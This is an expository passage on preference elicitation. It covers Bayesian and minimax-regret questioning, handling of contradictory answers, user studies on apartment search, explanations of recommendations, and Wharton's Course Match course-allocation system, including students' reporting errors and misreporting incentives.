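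Their system stops asking questions when the expected loss of its recommended strategy falls below a threshold. It estimates this loss by drawing many utility functions from its current probabilities and averaging the strategy's loss under each. In the clinic example, recommending a without asking has an expected loss of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, which is also the value of the perfect question. The two are always equal, so when the expected loss is small, no number of further questions could help much on average. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) suggests using the value of the next question to decide when to stop instead. With the two traits, that rule would stop at once, although the expected loss is still 0.75.

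### How few questions were enough

Chajewska and colleagues fitted the prior to four fifths of the women, tested the system on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. They answered the system's questions from the women's recorded utilities, so the test included no misunderstood questions. The ranges in the table cover mothers of different ages, and utilities run from 0 to 1.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
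|---|---|---|
| Questions, average | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Questions, most | 16 | 16 |
| Utility lost, average | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Utility lost, worst case | 0.28 | 0.087 |

Two to four questions are very few for a model with 108 outcomes. *Utility elicitation as a classification problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998) had tried assigning each new patient to a group of people with similar utilities. The newer method needed far fewer questions than this approach for a similar average loss under the looser threshold, and it had a much lower loss under the stricter one.

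The questions should also be fairly easy to answer. People are most reliable when the probability in a gamble is far from their point of indifference, and the average distance was 0.41 for the first question, 0.21 for the second and 0.13 for the third.

The system's average predicted loss was usually higher than the average actual loss, so it tended to ask more questions than necessary. But it sometimes stopped too early. In the worst case under the looser threshold, one woman would have lost 0.28, more than a quarter of the whole scale.

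### When answers contradict each other

Bayesian elicitation does not automatically protect against wrong answers. Chajewska and colleagues' system treats each answer as certain and gives zero probability to every utility function inconsistent with it, so a wrong answer does the same lasting damage as in the car-rental simulations.

Sometimes a mistake shows up because two answers contradict each other. The laptop buyer in the introduction preferred A to D, so her weight on speed, w, is at least 0.5. Suppose a questionnaire written in advance also asks her to choose between B and C, and she picks C. Then 85 − 50w ≥ 70 − 10w, so w ≤ 0.375. No weight satisfies both inequalities, so the feasible utility set is empty. The software can't calculate maximum regret and has no basis for a recommendation. Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial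 Spaces*, say that such inconsistencies are common in real recommendation systems.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) point out in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that comparisons between the current recommendation and its strongest rival can never produce a contradiction. The same is true of the bound queries about rental cars.

One repair is to add slack to the constraints. Vayanos and colleagues let a person choose x over y even if x is worth slightly less to her, by an amount ε, and they limit the sum of these errors to a budget Γ. The buyer's two answers become

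140w − 70 ≥ −ε₁ and 15 − 40w ≥ −ε₂, with ε₁ + ε₂ ≤ Γ.

The smallest total error that reconciles them is 5, at w = 0.5. With an error budget of 10, w can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.625, and laptop B is the best choice throughout that range. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) relaxes its inequalities in a similar way. Vayanos and colleagues derive the budget from an assumption about how much a person's utilities fluctuate at random, so their method still needs an estimate of how noisy the answers are.

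Another repair is to limit how many answers can be wrong instead of how wrong they can be. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) lets a fixed percentage of the answers be wrong, using a variable for each answer that can switch off its constraint. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) describes both kinds of repair. If one of the laptop buyer's two answers may be wrong, w can be at most 0.375 or at least 0.5. The system would still recommend B, but with a possible loss of 30, the same as before she answered anything.

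Vayanos and colleagues consider this second repair too cautious, because it allows large errors as readily as small ones. Their own version suits a buyer who wavers between two nearly equal laptops, but not one who clicks on the wrong picture. If her true weight is 0.3, choosing A over D is an error of 28 points, so an error budget of 10 rules out her true weight.

A Bayesian system can use a response model, which gives every answer a probability, including the wrong ones. The simplest assumes a constant error rate. At 10%, the buyer's two answers have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if w is above 0.5 or below 0.375, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it is in between. The contradiction makes some weights less likely but rules none out, and later answers can correct the picture. The logistic model makes mistakes more likely when the options are close in value:

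P(she picks x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ[u(x) − u(y)]))

γ describes how reliable she is. If x is better than y by 1/γ, she picks y by mistake about 27% of the time, and if it is better by 5/γ, less than 1% of the time. Newer Bayesian methods such as *qEUBO* (2023) also include a response model. The model can be wrong, and a system that overestimates a patient's reliability will give her mistaken answers too much weight. Researchers can check the model by asking people the same question several times.

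### A good shortlist is also a good question

Shopping sites often show several products at once, both to sell one of them and to learn from what the customer clicks on. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, proved that if she always picks the option she likes best, the best shortlist of a given size is also the best choice query of that size (a question that asks which of several options she prefers). The site therefore doesn't have to choose between showing products she would probably like and showing products that reveal the most about her.

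In the clinic example, the best shortlist of two is a and b. Type 1 picks a and type 2 picks b, for an average value of 8.8, the same as with the perfect question. Listing the options with the highest individual averages can work badly. Suppose a third option is worth 9 to type 1 and 0 to type 2. Its average of 6.3 is higher than b's 6, but a shortlist of a and this third option is worth only 7, and seeing a patient choose between them would not help the clinic.

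The proof compares two values of the same set of options. The set's value as a shortlist is the expected utility of the option the patient picks. Its value as a question is the expected utility of the system's best recommendation given her pick.

1. A set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a shortlist, because the system can always recommend the option she picked, and it may find something better.
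2. Take any question and replace each option in it with the recommendation the system would make if she picked that option. As a shortlist, the new set is worth at least as much as the original question, because she can now choose for herself among the recommendations the system would have made.
3. So no question can be worth more than the best shortlist, and by step 1 the best shortlist is worth at least that much as a question.

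The same argument works for minimax regret, with the worst case in place of the average. Among the five laptops, the best shortlist of two is A and C. Whatever the buyer's weight, her favourite of the two is at most 6.7 points worse than the best of the five, and no other pair guarantees that. B, the best single recommendation before any questions, isn't on the shortlist. If the system asks her to choose between A and C, minimax regret drops to 6.7 after either answer. The question in the introduction, A or D, only guarantees a drop to 10.

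The Bayesian result is weaker when customers make mistakes. With a constant error rate, it holds for sets of up to a given size, because the best set may be smaller than the maximum if customers might pick an extra product by accident. Under the logistic model, the best shortlist is only close to the best question. Viappiani and Boutilier bound the difference and report that it is small in practice. They prove nothing comparable for minimax regret, which has no natural way to represent noise. In both frameworks, the theorem also covers only the next question, so the best shortlist now may not be the best start to a series of questions.

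The theorem saves computing time because good shortlists are easier to find than good questions. With 506 products, calculating the best question directly took two weeks, while calculating the best shortlist took two days. A method that repeats the replacement in step 2 until the set stops improving took 0.05 seconds. It may not find the best set, but in the simulations it usually led to the right product within a few questions. The customer can stop whenever she likes, since every question contains a good recommendation.

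### Typical patients and unusual ones

The prior makes such short interviews possible because it already encodes what most women prefer. But the stopping rule controls the average loss over women like those in the database, and that average can be low even when the loss for an unusual woman is large. If the prior gives her utilities a probability of zero, no number of answers will change that. If it gives them a very low probability, the system may stop before her answers have outweighed the prior. The 51 women had also all been considering prenatal diagnosis, so they may be a poor guide to women who would not consider it.

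Chajewska and colleagues suggest adjusting the prior to a patient's circumstances. Practitioners had noticed, for instance, that women who personally know a child with Down's syndrome tend to assign a lower utility to having a child with the condition. This adjustment should help on average, but it won't help a woman whose preferences differ from those of others in her situation. When there is no suitable database, the prior has to come from another source, such as a language model.

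A regret bound holds for any woman, however unusual, as long as her answers are correct and the model has the right form. Updating it also takes less computation than a Bayesian update, since each answer just adds an inequality. Sauré and Vielma note in *Ellipsoidal Methods* that Bayesian updates often require integration over many dimensions, and *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) says that calculating the value of information exactly takes an extreme amount of computation.

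But a worst-case guarantee would take many more questions here. Three answers limit the utilities of at most three outcomes, and the adversary in the regret calculation could choose all the others freely. Viappiani and Boutilier name combinations of the two approaches as a goal for future work. Until a good combination exists, a clinic that uses a prior can protect unusual patients by asking more questions before it stops. In Chajewska and colleagues' test, the stricter threshold added about four or five questions on average and cut the largest loss from 0.28 to 0.087. That reduction seems well worth a few more minutes for a decision this serious.

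## Finding an apartment: how real people got on with regret-based advice

The simulated car-rental customers answered every question perfectly, and the answers about prenatal testing came from a database. Neither test could show whether people can cope with the questions or will trust the advice. Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) studied both issues in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*. Their 40 participants used UTPref, a system that helps students find rental housing.

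Like the car-rental system, UTPref scores small groups of attributes (the generalised additive form) and uses minimax regret to choose its recommendations. Braziunas and Boutilier wanted to know whether this leads users to the best apartment or one nearly as good, and whether users understand and accept the minimax regret rule. They also asked whether questions that are strictly valid for the generalised additive form work better than simpler ones.

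### Asking about a balcony

Suppose one group of attributes contains street noise and the balcony, and another contains the balcony and the floor. Because the groups overlap, as some did for the rental cars, a valid question about noise and balconies has to mention a floor, which a simpler question would leave out. The table gives invented examples of the main types of question.

| Query | Example |
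|---|---|
| Local comparison | On the second floor, would you rather have a balcony on a noisy street or no balcony on a quiet one? |
| Local bound | On the second floor, would you rather have a balcony on a noisy street for certain, or a 60% chance of a balcony on a quiet street and otherwise no balcony on a noisy one? |
| Global comparison | Would you rather rent this apartment or that one? |
| Global bound | Would you rather have this apartment for certain, or a 60% chance of the best possible apartment and otherwise the worst? |

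Braziunas and Boutilier had worked out such queries in 2007 for configuring products and searching product databases. Comparisons are easier to answer than bounds, and questions about one group are easier than questions about whole apartments. The gambles also rely on people weighing probabilities as expected utility theory prescribes. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* cites strong psychological evidence that they often don't.

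### What the renters thought of it

*Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (Boutilier, 2009) summarizes a user study then under review, almost certainly the one discussed here. Participants found minimax regret comprehensible and reasonably intuitive. The questions led them to near-optimal choices much faster and with less effort than searching a small database. They were very satisfied with the process, although they accepted some types of question more readily than others.

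Boutilier gave no figures for these results, so we don't know how far the recommended apartments fell short of the renters' own favourites or how much time the questions saved. Still, the comparison with browsing is encouraging. Browsing should work best on a small database like this one, since someone can look through a hundred listings in an evening but not ten thousand.

Boutilier concluded that additive models are unrealistic, so the groups are worth having, but that the machinery for asking about them "soundly" is overkill. Perhaps renters who are asked simpler questions fill in the unstated floor themselves, or perhaps the error is small compared with the usual inaccuracy of people's answers. But if a renter was thinking of the ground floor when she answered, the inequality in the model isn't quite the one she agreed to, and the regret bound becomes an estimate.

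Forty people looking for student housing are a narrow basis for generalizing, and few other studies have tested the method on people. *Efficient Exact Computation of Setwise Minimax Regret for Interactive Preference Elicitation* (Toffano, Viappiani and Wilson, 2021) cites only one study with real users as evidence that regret-based recommendations work in practice. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* has since reported a trial with 30 participants, mostly university students. They took about as long in total with the new method, which lets people skip questions, as with an older one, which makes them select the relevant attributes first and then answer every question.

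### Starting with apartments instead of questions

Boutilier also criticized the standard questions for using a fixed vocabulary and giving people no chance to explore or form their preferences. A renter may not know she cares about street noise until she sees an apartment above a bar.

In example critiquing, the system shows the user some apartments and she says what she likes or dislikes about them. Apt Decision, an early system of this kind, asked for a few criteria and then displayed sample apartments. Shearin and Lieberman write in *Intelligent Profiling by Example* that users could react to any feature of any apartment in any order, and learned which features mattered to them as they discovered the details.

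*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) explains the method with the example of a student looking for housing in Switzerland.

| Option | Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | room | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 500 | room | 32 | yes |
| 3 | 600 | apartment | 14 | no |
| 4 | 600 | studio | 5 | no |
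| 5 | 650 | apartment | 32 | no |
| 6 | 700 | studio | 2 | yes |
| 7 | 800 | apartment | 7 | no |

At first she asks only for a low rent. She would also like an unfurnished place less than 10 minutes from the university, but she hasn't said so. Option 4 would suit her best overall.

Some tools keep track of only the current example. Such a tool shows her option 1, and when she objects to the furniture, it moves to option 3, the most similar unfurnished one. When she says 14 minutes is too far, it moves to option 7, and when she says 800 francs is too much, it returns to option 3. She can repeat this cycle forever without seeing option 4. A tool that adds each critique to a model of her preferences avoids this problem. It also shows option 3 after she objects to the furniture, but when she objects to the distance, it still takes the rent and furniture into account, so it shows option 4.

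Asking her questions in a fixed order could also have led to a bad recommendation. Suppose the system had begun by asking whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't care, but she might say "apartment" because apartments are more likely to be unfurnished. The system would then favour option 3 or even option 7 over the studio she would like best. Viappiani and colleagues call a preference like this a means objective, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's term for one that stands in for what a person really wants.

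People can only criticise the options they see. If someone asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life, the best matches may all have 14-inch screens and weigh about 3 kilograms, and she may never think to mention weight. Viappiani and colleagues therefore add suggestions, such as a lighter laptop, that could appeal to her if she has a preference she hasn't yet stated.

They tested this with 40 people, each of whom used the tool both with and without suggestions. Participants then reviewed all the options in detail, and if someone switched to a different option, the researchers counted the search as a failure. Suggestions increased the success rate by up to 78%, for about the same effort.

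This measure is stricter than Boutilier's "near-optimal" because anything other than the favourite counts equally as a miss, however close it is. It also assumes that the final review reveals what the person wanted all along, although looking through every option may have changed her mind.

The two approaches also differ in how they handle attributes the renter hasn't mentioned. In example critiquing, these attributes don't affect the ranking, and the suggestions are there to prompt her to mention them. A regret-based system includes every attribute in the database from the start, with wide limits on its importance. If she has said nothing about furniture, the worst-case calculation can assume that it is very important to her, and regret stays high until the system has asked about it or found that it can't matter much. So a regret bound does protect her against criteria she forgot, as long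 as they are in the database.

Some criteria are in the database only indirectly. One driver calls a car safe because of its airbags and crash-test ratings, another because of its brakes and tyres. Boutilier and colleagues let the user name such a feature herself. The system adds a bonus for cars she considers safe, asks, for example, whether a particular car is safe in her view, and keeps all the definitions that fit her answers. It then calculates regret over the remaining definitions and utilities, and can often recommend a car without learning her full definition. If the bonus is 10 points and every other car is more than 10 points behind the recommended one on its ordinary features, safety can't change the advice. Judgments such as "cute" need different treatment, since no combination of catalogue attributes defines them.

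### How much effort people will make

People do not always prefer shorter and easier questions. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies of what people want from such systems. In the first, participants described their holiday preferences by rating, sorting or expressing feelings, sometimes for whole holidays and sometimes for single attributes such as beaches or mountains. They liked the methods that took little thought, but when a method let them express more, the effort it took did not predict how much they liked it.

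The second study found that how much detail people are willing to give depended on how well they knew the item and what they thought of it. They preferred to add a feeling rather than use a finer rating scale. In the third study, participants tried four prototypes, each built for a different style of thinking, and then helped design an interface. They found it useful to explore how their interests and preferences affected which outcomes looked desirable, but they did not want to do work that seemed unnecessary.

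On this evidence, the yes-or-no gamble is an unattractive way to ask, because it takes a lot of thought and lets the renter express very little. Comparisons have a problem too, because they force people to face trade-offs. Pommeranz and colleagues cite an experiment by Aloysius and colleagues in which people accepted a decision support system less readily when it made them compare attributes in pairs than when they rated each attribute separately. The comparisons took more effort and caused more inner conflict, so people thought the system less accurate, though its advice wasn't necessarily worse. A renter's satisfaction, including the high satisfaction in Boutilier's summary, is therefore weak evidence of how good her apartment is.

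### What a regret bound tells a renter

Pommeranz and colleagues also describe Kramer's finding that consumers more often choose a recommendation that matches their measured preferences if they can easily see how the system measured those preferences. An explanation can show them this. The obvious way to explain a regret-based recommendation is to give the renter the bound on her regret. If her answers and the model are right, no apartment now on the list is better for her than the recommended one by more than that amount.

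Regret-based advice is sometimes persuasive. In one of Boutilier's examples, three utility functions are still possible, and the first option has utilities of 7, 7 and 1 under them. The second has 8, 2 and 1, and the third has 2 under all three. Minimax regret selects the first option, which is never more than 1 point behind the best. A rule that maximises worst-case utility would select the third, which could be 6 points behind. Most renters would probably see the sense in taking the first.

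Toffano and colleagues give an example that is harder to defend. It has three options, each scored on two criteria, such as cost and quality, where higher scores are better.

| Option | Cost score | Quality score | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The weights on the two criteria add up to 1 and are otherwise unknown. Minimax regret recommends option 1, which is worth 4 whatever the weights are. But the better of the other two is always worth at least 6, so option 1 cannot be the renter's favourite, and the software can calculate this before asking her anything. The bound of 6 is correct, but presenting option 1 simply as the best apartment for her would be misleading. Asking her to choose between options 2 and 3 would be better, because whichever she picks is her favourite of all three.

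The bound also has no obvious unit, and few people would know what to make of a possible loss of 6 points of utility. If the system has learned that 100 francs of monthly rent are worth 4 points to the user, it can instead report that a better apartment might be worth up to 150 francs a month more to her. She can then decide whether to answer more questions. Even in francs, the bound doesn't show how likely such a loss is or why the recommended apartment is better than the one she already liked.

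### Reasons made from the renter's own answers

One way to give her a reason is to use trade-offs that she has already accepted. Khaled Belahcène and colleagues have developed explanations of this kind from what they call preference swaps. Suppose the system recommends apartment R, and the renter asks why it didn't choose apartment S. Earlier she said that, other things being equal, she would rather

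1. pay 700 francs and live 10 minutes from the university than pay 600 and live 25 minutes away;
2. have her own kitchen and no furniture than a shared kitchen and furniture;
3. live on a quiet street without a balcony than on a noisy street with one.

The system can then lead her from R to S, one answer at a time.

| | Rent | Minutes | Kitchen | Furnished | Street | Balcony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
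| R | 700 | 10 | own | no | quiet | no |
| After swap 1 | 600 | 25 | own | no | quiet | no |
| After swap 2 | 600 | 25 | shared | yes | quiet | no |
| S, after swap 3 | 600 | 25 | shared | yes | noisy | yes |

By her own account, each row is better than the next, so R is better than S. In the additive model, this follows from adding three inequalities, and she doesn't need to see any weights. The two apartments in the middle can be hypothetical.

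Such a chain can also expose a mistaken answer, which a bound of 150 francs alone would not do. The methods for rental cars and prenatal tests could not detect wrong answers. If a renter reads the second step and realises that she misunderstood the question about kitchens, she can say so, and the system can drop that constraint and recalculate.

The chain works only if each trade-off holds regardless of the other attributes. If a balcony is worth more to her on a high floor, an answer about second-floor apartments doesn't justify a swap on the sixth. In a system like UTPref, each swap would have to keep any attribute that affects the trade-off, such as the floor, at the value she had in mind when she answered.

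Often no chain leads from the recommended option to the alternative. A chain from R to S proves that R is at least as good as S under every utility function that fits the user's answers, so the pairwise regret of choosing R instead of S can't be above zero. The laptop buyer had said only that she preferred A to D. The system recommended A, although B might have been up to 10 points better for her, so no chain of her answers can lead from A to B. The system could honestly explain that A is better if the weight on speed is above 0.625 and B is better if it is below. This would also show her that the next question should settle which side of 0.625 her weight is on.

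A chain may be impossible even when the answers settle the comparison. Suppose a user prefers a private kitchen and a balcony to a parking space and a lift, and prefers a private kitchen and a parking space to a balcony and a lift. Adding the two inequalities of the additive model cancels the balcony and the parking space, which leaves the kitchen worth at least as much as the lift. But if she is comparing an apartment that has only the kitchen with one that has only the lift, neither answer provides a first step, because there is no balcony or parking space to trade. The system can still explain the result by supposing the opposite. If the lift were worth more to her than the kitchen, her answers would contradict each other, because the first would mean that she values the balcony more than the parking space and the second would mean the reverse.

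## Course allocation at Wharton: reporting errors and added comparison questions

UTPref advised each renter separately, but a system that assigns scarce seats in university courses has to consider all students' preferences at once. In 2013 the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, introduced such a system to replace an auction in which students bid points for courses. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system builds schedules for about 1,700 MBA students from up to 350 courses a semester.

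UTPref could stop asking questions once it had found a good apartment. Course Match needs each student's ranking of all her possible schedules, because nobody can tell in advance which of her favourites will be unavailable to her. There may be hundreds of millions of possible schedules, so she reports a few numbers and the software calculates the ranking from them.

### What students report

A student gives each course a value from 0 to 100 and can add an adjustment between −200 and 200 for any pair of courses. The utility of a schedule is the sum of its course values, with half-credit courses counting half, plus the adjustments for any pairs it contains. Suppose she values entrepreneurship at 80 and venture capital at 70. With an adjustment of +30, the two together are worth 180. With −70, they are worth 80, the same as entrepreneurship alone. The software shows her the schedules with the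 highest utility, so she can change her numbers if the order looks wrong.

This is the generalised additive form from the car-rental problem, with groups of at most two courses. It can't represent some preferences. Suppose three finance courses overlap so much that a student gains nothing from taking a second, but taking all three earns her a certificate. She values each course at 40 and gives each pair an adjustment of −40.

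| Courses taken | True utility | Utility according to her report |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 40 | 40 |
| Any two | 40 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| All three | 90 | 120 − 120 = 0 |

No other numbers would help. Call the values a, b and c, and the adjustments p(ab), p(bc) and p(ac). A second course adds nothing to the first, so b + p(ab) = 0, c + p(bc) = 0 and a + p(ac) = 0. The three left-hand sides add up to the utility of taking all three courses. That utility is therefore zero, so the software must rate the certificate no higher than an empty schedule.

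An adjustment of +90 for all three courses together would solve the problem. Wharton considered adjustments for three or more courses but decided they would make reporting too complicated. Other preferences can be expressed in the language but are tedious to enter. For example, a student who wants at most one of ten similar courses must enter 45 adjustments.

### From reports to schedules

Course Match gives every second-year student a budget of 5,000 points, and first-year students somewhat less. The software looks for course prices that leave no course too full when it buys each student the highest-ranked schedule she can afford. The points have no other use, and students can't save them for the next semester.

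The budgets can't be exactly equal. If two students with 5,000 points each want the last seat in a course above all else, both can buy it at any price up to 5,000, and neither can buy it at a higher price. Course Match therefore adds a small random amount to each budget, at most about 80 points for a second-year student. If one of the two has 5,001 points and the other has fewer, only the first can buy the seat at a price of 5,001. Keeping budgets nearly equal also limits envy. In theory, if one student prefers the schedule of another with about the same budget, removing a single course from that schedule would end her envy.

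The computation has three stages. The software first searches for prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats, mostly by raising the prices of overfull courses and lowering those of courses with empty seats. It then raises prices further until no course exceeds its limit. Finally, it increases all budgets by 10% and lets students take turns improving their schedules with the remaining seats. For the spring 2014 semester, the first stage ran for 48 hours on seven servers.

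### How accurate the reports were

The new system depends on students reporting their preferences accurately. Before Wharton adopted it, Budish and Kessler tested it on 132 of the school's MBA students (*Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, 2016). The students used both the old auction and the new system to choose from 25 real courses for the coming semester. They had ten minutes to enter their values and adjustments. Afterwards, each student saw up to 19 pairs of schedules and said which schedule in each pair she preferred, and how strongly. Some pairs compared her schedule from the new system with her schedule from the auction. Others compared her own schedule with another student's, or with the one she would have received with a larger or smaller budget.

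Budish and Kessler treated these choices as the students' true preferences and checked the reports against them. The two disagreed in 15.6% of 1,661 comparisons, and three quarters of the students had at least one disagreement. Most disagreements were small, with a median gap of 38 points, or about 13% of the utility of the schedule the report ranked higher. When students strongly preferred one schedule, their reports disagreed with their choices only 7.9% of the time.

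Students used little of the reporting language. On average they entered values for half of the courses and made about one adjustment, and the median student made none. They also had more trouble reporting the sizes of their values than the order. Ignoring adjustments, the order alone shows that a student prefers a schedule of her first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth favourite courses to one of her second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. But whether she prefers her first, second, eighth, ninth and tenth favourites to the five in between depends on how much she likes each course. Reports were 21 percentage points more likely to be wrong when the comparison depended on the sizes of the values. There was weaker evidence that some students cared about things they had no way to report, such as having a class every day from Monday to Thursday.

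The errors eliminated much of the new system's advantage over the auction. The table counts students who did better under one system or the other and leaves out ties and unclear cases.

| | New system better | Auction better |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred schedule, according to students' choices | 56 | 42 |
| Preferred schedule, according to their reports | 79 | 35 |
| Less envy, according to their choices | 40 | 23 |
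| Less envy, according to their reports | 35 | 4 |

The rows based on reports show how well the system would have done if every report had been accurate. Its lead was much smaller when measured by the students' own choices, and the 56 to 42 result is only weak evidence that they preferred its schedules at all. Budish and Kessler concluded that the reports were accurate enough for the new system to beat the auction, but that the mistakes did real harm.

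The choices were also imperfect. Students whose two schedules differed compared them at the start and again at the end, and 17 of 115 changed their answers. They couldn't report indifference, so some may have picked at random between two schedules they liked equally. If the changes instead came from mistakes, and each answer had the same independent chance of being one, that chance would be about 8%. So some of the 15.6% may come from unstable choices, a problem discussed further in the case of the kidney patients.

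The students in the laboratory also knew that they would not get these schedules, and their only reward was a chance of winning $250. Students may report their preferences more carefully when real courses depend on them, and Wharton also gave them extensive training, especially in expressing how strongly they prefer one course to another. In the first year of real use, the share of students satisfied with their schedules rose from 45% to 64%, and the share who considered the allocation fair rose from 28% to 65%. But nobody repeated the comparisons, so the error rate when real courses are at stake is unknown. Budish and colleagues call the satisfaction scores indirect evidence. Students could well be happier than they were with the unpopular auction and still lose courses because of their own reporting errors.

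### Correcting a report with comparisons

If people make mistakes with numbers but can choose between two schedules, the obvious remedy is to ask them to make a few choices too. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, designed a version of Course Match that does this. A student first fills in the usual form. The software trains a neural network on her numbers to predict her utility for any schedule, calculates provisional prices, and then asks her to compare schedules she could probably afford. It retrains the network on her answers and finally uses the network's predictions to buy her schedule.

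The paper illustrates the idea with four courses and a simple additive model in place of the network. The student wants two courses and can afford any pair except 1 and 2.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Best affordable pair | True utility of that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Her report | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
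| After one answer | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| After two answers | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

According to her report, courses 2 and 4 are worth 122 and courses 1 and 4 are worth 120. The software shows her both pairs, and she picks 1 and 4, so it raises its estimate for course 1 and lowers the one for course 2. It then shows her 1 and 3 alongside 1 and 4, and she picks 1 and 3. The software now ranks the right pair first, although none of its four estimates has to be exactly right.

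Her first answer contradicts her report, so no utility function could satisfy both as strict constraints. Soumalias and colleagues instead fit the model loosely to the report and more closely to the answers, because they expect comparisons to contain fewer errors. They use the logistic response model from the section on prenatal testing for the answers.

The software keeps a sorted list of the schedules the student has already compared and uses it to choose the next question. It takes the affordable schedule with the highest predicted utility that isn't on the list and asks her to compare it with the one in the middle, then with the one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on until it finds the schedule's place. After 25 answers it can rank at least ten schedules, which gives the order of at least 45 pairs. If it compared each new schedule only with her current favourite, 25 answers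 might give the order of only 25 pairs.

To test the system, Soumalias and colleagues simulated groups of 100 students choosing from 25 courses, with the students' reporting mistakes modelled on Budish and Kessler's results. In the table, 100 is the average utility when the system fully knows every student's preferences.

| | Average utility | Utility of the worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Course Match, usual mistakes | 79.3 | 41.5 |
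| With 1 comparison | 80.1 | 42.6 |
| With 5 comparisons | 85.2 | 49.0 |
| With 10 comparisons | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| With 20 comparisons | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| With 10 random comparisons | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| Course Match, no mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |

In simulations, ten comparisons raised average utility by 10.5% and the worst-off student's by 25.8%. Soumalias and colleagues give 7–11% and 17–29% as their main ranges for ten comparisons, but the gains reached 24.2% and 66.0% when they made the simulated students' reports less accurate. Ten random comparisons had almost no effect, so the gain depends on asking about schedules that students would like and could get.

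The simulated students lost an average of 19.5 points to reporting mistakes and regained 8.3 of them by answering ten comparison questions. They lost only 1.2 points to the limits of the reporting language, but the researchers had given them preferences that pairwise adjustments happened to describe well. The 1.2-point figure is therefore weak evidence of how many real students have preferences the language can't express, like the student who wants the certificate. A neural network could in principle learn her preferences if the software happened to ask about the right schedules.

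The simulated students also answered every comparison correctly. Soumalias and colleagues report that the gains stay high even when many answers are wrong, but they had not tested the system on real students. As a next step, they propose a trial at a school that already uses Course Match, and asking each student afterwards to compare her schedule with the one the old version would have given her.

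*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later proposed that a student describe what she wants in a paragraph and let a language model answer all the comparison queries for her. She could write, for example, that she wants the three finance courses only as a set. In simulations, this raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3%, compared with 14.2% when students answered 20 queries themselves. But another language model wrote the descriptions from the students' exact utilities, whereas a real student will probably forget things. The simulation also gave every course unlimited seats, so it tested only how well the system learns preferences.

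### When a false report could pay

Because students compete for seats, they might gain by misreporting their preferences. Misreporting was routine in Wharton's old auction. A student who expected a course to have empty seats did best to bid almost nothing for it, however much she wanted it, and save her points for another course.

In Course Match, a student has little to gain from misreporting her preferences. At fixed prices, the software buys the best schedule she can afford according to her report, so a false report can't get her a better one. To gain from a false report, she would have to lower the price of a course she wants and still have the software buy it for her. Pretending not to want the course might lower its price, but then she wouldn't get it. Among 1,700 students, one report seldom changes a price much. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof in the large if the gain from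 misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows.

Real schools may not be large enough for this guarantee to mean much. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, point out that the formal result requires far more students than there are possible rankings of schedules, which no school will ever have. They had developed a much faster way to calculate the prices, so they could look for profitable lies directly. Their program took real reports from three schools, changed a student's course values step by step, and recalculated the allocation to see whether she did better. It found few or no profitable lies at two schools, but at the third it found a simple one that the researchers had failed to predict in over a year on the project.

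Their new method makes tiny changes to budgets so that demand matches the seats exactly, and the weakness was in a rule meant to keep these changes fair. The rule forbade changes that would make a student envy anyone ranked below her in a random order. But a student could fake envy by reporting a low value for a course she loves that always has free seats. She would then seem to envy someone whose schedule lacks that course, and the system would have to compensate her, even though she would still get the course. The researchers fixed this by counting such courses as available to everyone when they check for envy, and profitable lies became much harder to find. They searched only for simple lies, so students might still discover cleverer ones.

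Soumalias and colleagues say that adding comparison queries doesn't change the basic argument, because one student's answers still hardly affect the prices. They also train a separate network for each student. A shared network might learn faster, but it would let a student influence how the system represents other students' preferences, and it would give everyone a reason to wait until the others had answered.

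The argument depends on the software interpreting a student's report correctly. The student who wants the certificate would do better to report 30 for each finance course and no adjustments, which gives the set its true value of 90. She then risks paying for a second course that is useless to her, but if she describes her pairs honestly, the software will never buy the set for the certificate. Learned models have a similar problem, because a truthful answer about two schedules can make the predictions for others worse. Soumalias and colleagues simulated students who each answered ten queries truthfully while prices stayed fixed. In their main setting, 78.5% got a schedule they liked better than the one from their report alone, and 10.4% got one they liked less. A student can't know beforehand which group she will be in, so she has little to exploit, and on average she gains by answering truthfully.

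## Bets and prices: when the form of the question changes the preference

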